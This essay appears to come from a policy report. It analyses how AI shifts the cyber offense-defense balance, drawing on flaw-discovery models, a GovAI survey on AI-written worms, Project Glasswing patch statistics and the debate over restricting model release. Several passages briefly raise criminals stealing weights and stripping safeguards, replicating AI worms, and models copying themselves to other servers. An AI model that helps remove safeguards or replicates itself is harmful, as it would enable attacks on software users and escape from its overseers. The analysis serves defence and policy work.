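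Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes an older model in which attackers and defenders found the same bugs only 9% of the time in young software and 0.8% of the time in mature software. Fixing one more bug in a mature program therefore almost never took one away from an attacker. In the same model, better search tools reduced the attackers' stock of bugs much faster than rewards for individual bugs did, and AI may be the best such tool yet.

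### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders get better at finding flaws together. In their simplest model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds D at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. On average, the attacker is left with this many zero-days:

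A × (N − D) / N

For a program with 100 flaws, equal progress on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, it has already repaired most of those the attacker discovers. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is worth far more than twice as much finished as half built, because an attacker can go through the gap.

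The same formula shows how much it matters who has the better AI. If the defender finds 90 flaws and the attacker finds 50, the attacker can use 5 of them. If those numbers are reversed, the attacker can use 45.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern holds when either assumption is relaxed, and that the defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws. A more important assumption is that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Defenders win in the long run only if they can find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers create new ones. AI now writes a great deal of code, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says some experts warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of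 its work.

### When the search does not run dry

Lohn and Jackson are less optimistic about finding nearly every flaw. If AI keeps finding new flaws for years, as people do in their model, defenders may need a long time to find nearly all of them.

They conclude that a fast tool is better than a creative one for removing a program's flaws before release, and that more creative tools could be counterproductive because they would keep finding flaws for defenders to manage. Relying on the fast tool works only while attackers lack the creative one. Once attackers have it, they can find the flaws that the fast search missed, and the defender needs it too.

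Lohn and Jackson also modeled phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to get into an organization. Each extra message raises the chance that somebody falls for one, but also the chance that somebody or something reports one.

| Situation | Best number of messages for the attacker | Chance of getting in undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes as well as a person who researches each target | 9 | 84% |
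| The same, with much better automatic detection | 2 | 28% |

To return to the original 28%, the defender's software has to catch 25% of the messages, up from 1%. AI therefore leaves the balance between attacker and defender unchanged only if detection improves this much at the same time as the writing improves. The inputs are rough, and the model assumes that defenders can use one report to find all the other messages in the campaign.

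Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might change each. For instance, defenders design their own networks and can watch everything that happens on them, while attackers choose when and whom to strike and can tolerate mistakes that would be unacceptable in a hospital's security software. Lohn concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI favors. The paper treats access separately, distinguishing AI whose developers control who uses it from AI that has spread to everyone.

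### Access and time

The defense-dominance view assumes that defenders will have AI at least as good as the attackers' and enough time to use it before the attackers use theirs. Its supporters often leave this assumption unstated.

Giving defenders a new model on the same day as attackers is not enough to protect software already in use. If the maker of the garden centers' stock program and a criminal both get the model on Monday, the criminal may have a working exploit by Tuesday. Even if the maker has found the same flaw by then, it still has to write and test a patch, and the technician has to install it on forty computers.

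Halstead and Righetti, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), broke the effect of AI on worms into seven factors.

| Factor | Whom AI helps | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding flaws | Unclear | Both sides can use it |
| Overlap between the flaws each side finds | Unclear | Automation may increase it, while different models and prompts may reduce it |
| Writing exploits | Attackers | They can attack sooner |
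| Writing patches | Defenders | They can repair sooner |
| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to about three months | AI does less to speed up this step |
| Repairing software before release | Defenders, in the longer term | Checked versions gradually replace old ones |
| Warning shots | Defenders, in the longer term | Major attacks push people to improve security |

Because of these factors, they forecast higher risk in the first two weeks to three months after a capable model's release, and gains for defenders after 6 to 12 months. The 6-to-12-month estimate is based on how often companies replace software, since Apple and Google each release a new operating system about once a year. It fits phones much better than a hospital scanner that runs the same software for fifteen years.

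The last factor, that outbreaks push defenders to improve security, offers little reassurance about replicating AI. The worms of the early 2000s pushed Microsoft to improve Windows, but people could clean up after those worms. Copies of an AI that survive the first outbreak could still be spreading while everyone improves their security.

A shift toward attackers also need not increase the number of attacks. Researchers usually measure the balance by cost. If a company spends $3 million on security and an attacker needs $1 million to get in, the ratio is 3 to 1, and AI that halves the attacker's cost raises it to 6 to 1. But a state with no wish to release a worm won't release one just because it has become cheaper. Halstead and Righetti point out that AI could even reduce the number of worms in such a case, since defenders would also be repairing more flaws. The attacker's cost matters most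 where many people are willing to attack and lack only the skill.

### What GovAI's survey found

Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters how much AI would raise the risk of data-damaging worms. They ran the survey in waves between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each.

Respondents first estimated the risk in 2026 if AI stopped improving. They then had to assume that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits within three months. By default, they also had to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

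| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, without AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with the assumed AI ability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the assumed AI ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

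The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled in both groups. The dollar figures are less believable, because even the estimates without AI progress are at least ten times the historical rate. Between 2009 and 2025, worms that each caused at least $1 billion in damage cost about $1 billion a year on average. Halstead and Righetti call the dollar figures implausible and put more weight on their own risk model, in which the assumed ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

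Even the damage estimates for past worms are uncertain. One study of NotPetya added $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large companies to an estimated $7.3 billion in profits lost by their customers. It did not subtract the sales that rival firms gained, and it left out companies in Ukraine, where most of the infections were. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion for WannaCry. They think a worst-case version of either could have approached $100 billion. For a worm today, they use a rough upper limit of $150 billion, taken from a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's.

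The survey also compared two ways of limiting access to the model. In one, companies would keep it on their own computers, train it to refuse requests for exploits, and fix weaknesses in those safeguards. In the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters would get an unrestricted version four months before anyone could download it.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would lower the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Many worried that skilled attackers would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Respondents often doubted that a four-month head start would be enough to deal with so many flaws, and some thought the open release afterwards would cancel the benefit.

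The survey overstates how well the first policy could work in practice, because respondents had to assume that no open-weight model in 2026 would be meaningfully better than Meta's Llama 3.1 from July 2024. Open-weight models have improved far beyond that, as the worm experiments show. The answers therefore reflect the combined effect of a company's safeguards and a two-year freeze on open-weight progress, which no company can impose by itself.

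The respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach the assumed ability now look too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 or 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the GovAI report gives both sets of years). In early 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. In another test, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch.

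Halstead and Righetti do not think AI had met their condition when they finished writing. No version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, and expert teams with large computing budgets had obtained its results. Mythos's most worm-like exploit worked on FreeBSD, an operating system that few servers use. But they could not rule out that a freely downloadable model as good as Mythos would meet the condition.

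### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic (2026) announced it on April 7 with Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation and other partners. The partners could use Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, to search their software for vulnerabilities. The program later added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

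Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

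Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first public count of repairs, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest count on November 2.

| Date | Flaws reported to open-source projects | Known to be patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 22, 2026 | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
| November 2, 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

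The percentage doubled, but the backlog grew from about 1,500 flaws to about 4,500. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day, and the projects patched about three.

These totals do not show how many patches came in time. The usual deadline is 90 days, after which the finder may publish the details. That period had ended by late August for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches as of September. Even if all of them were for this first group, only 26% of the group would have been patched by then. The true share could be somewhat higher because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

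VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower figure, counting 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the 217 as the project's result. But most of those findings had never reached the people who could fix them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every crash or suspected flaw as a "candidate" before anyone has checked it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the public list covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. The 12% is a better measure of how open-source projects are coping, but outsiders have no measure for the project's partners.

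VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the affected projects rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the projects rated only 51.3% that way. The curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, but its detailed list showed 202. However, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it could trace to Anthropic, so the backlog has not yet led to widespread break-ins.

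Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts a flaw as repaired as soon as the defender finds it, so it overstates the defender's advantage when repair is slow. If each side finds 90 out of 100 flaws, the model leaves the attacker with 9 it can use. If the defender has repaired only 12% of the 90 it found, the attacker can use about 80.

Repair was much faster when organizations fixed their own code. In three weeks, businesses patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly sold model weaker than Mythos. In the same update, Anthropic explains that open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who must first receive and understand an outsider's report. Some had asked the company to slow down. More working hours would probably help those volunteers more than a better model would.

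### How long the lead lasts

Sources also disagree about how much of a lead Mythos gave defenders. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. There is less doubt about its ability to write exploits. Halstead and Righetti say that exploit writing lagged behind flaw-finding until Mythos improved it dramatically. If Schneier is right, the advantage that only the partners had was mostly the ability to show which flaws were dangerous. Anthropic itself says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, so attackers could start looking without Mythos.

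OpenAI had caught up by December at the latest. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's earlier simulated attacks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken over the institute's harder, undefended network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never taken over that network.

After a rival company develops the same ability, criminals still have to get around a hosted model's safeguards, steal the weights or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which copies part of its ability without access to its weights. All of these routes shorten defenders' lead, and theft of the weights could end it immediately.

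Halstead and Righetti cite a 2025 estimate that open-weight models were about six months behind the leaders. CSIS reports that most assessments expect China either to have models like Mythos already or to develop them in slightly less than a year. On the first estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would have been due around October 2026. Defenders would only just have begun to benefit by then, if the 6 to 12 months are right. (The six-month lag is for AI in general, and the lag in hacking may be different.)

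A steady lag can still protect defenders, even if each lead is short. When attackers are always six months behind, they keep getting models that defenders have already used for six months. What matters is whether defenders can finish repairing what one generation of models finds before attackers get it:

time to check and report + time to patch + time to install < attackers' lag

Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of owners of widely used software install a patch within two weeks to three months. Together, the two steps take one to three and a half months, which is shorter than a six-month lag and slightly shorter than the four-month head start in the survey. But this total leaves out the wait before anyone starts work on the patch. An open-source project that receives reports of flaws seven times as fast as it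 repairs them will fall further behind however long the lag is.

### Why a head start needs restriction

Defenders can have a head start only while someone withholds the model from everyone else. The head start from Glasswing existed because Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos. In May the company wrote that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. By June it had released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards against hacking, so selected organizations had exclusive access to a model of this class for about two months.

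Hardening with AI therefore relies on the kind of restriction that it is supposed to make unnecessary. This restriction is much easier to enforce than a ban on replicating AI because it applies only to the few companies that train the strongest models, has to last only until defenders have repaired their software, and doesn't require finding a worm's author. But where it depends on each company's goodwill, a single competitor can end the head start for everyone by publishing equally good weights, which it can't take back.

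Governments could make the delay more dependable. An American executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a 30-day review of new frontier models before release. CSIS supports the idea and wants reviewers to look for dangerous abilities and for behavior such as a model copying itself to other servers. However, 30 days is a very short head start for defenders. It is long enough to write an average patch, but leaves owners at most about two weeks to install it.

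Supporters of a ban can argue that a longer delay before new open-weight models are released would give defenders more time. If a law held back these models for two years instead of six months, even slow organizations could replace much of their old software. The law would need to apply in China as well, or the delay would end when a Chinese company published its next model.

### Defenders who are left out

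Withholding a model also keeps it from most defenders. Glasswing's first partners were among the world's richest technology companies and banks, and even 200 organizations are very few compared with the millions of businesses, hospitals and local authorities that run software. Halstead and Righetti note that safeguards against writing exploits also hinder defenders, who often need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. When a government directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable in June, defenders lost access along with everyone else.

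Security specialists have long disagreed about whether to publish tools that criminals can also use. Many do publish them, and one example is Metasploit, a free collection of exploits for testing one's own systems. Supporters of openness argue that open release lets thousands of people search for flaws that four large companies would never look for, such as those in a regional water company's billing system.

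*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the debate to "trailing-edge" organizations, which are slow to adopt new defenses. It draws on Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that when total investment is low, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker. A hospital with one technician, for example, invests little in security and has repaired few of its weaknesses, so if both sides get better AI, the attacker at first finds more ways in.

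That is a reason to help the hospital, but it does not clearly support open release. The hospital did not write most of its software, so it is safer if Microsoft fixes Windows before attackers get the model. The hospital gains much less from having the model itself if nobody there has time to use it. Early access for large software makers can therefore protect small customers, as long as patches reach them automatically. Early access does not fix the hospital's own mistakes, such as a shared administrator password, but an ordinary public model can already look for many of those.

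The case for wider access is stronger for software developers without the backing of a large company. Anthropic lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the safeguards, which could help these developers without removing those safeguards for everyone. Several of GovAI's respondents thought companies would still find it hard to tell criminals from genuine researchers.

Open-source volunteers would also need help sorting through bug reports and patching flaws. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security, to help them with the sorting. CSIS wants Congress to pay for repairs at open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. At 2026 rates, open-source projects would need to patch about seven times as many flaws a day to keep the backlog from growing.
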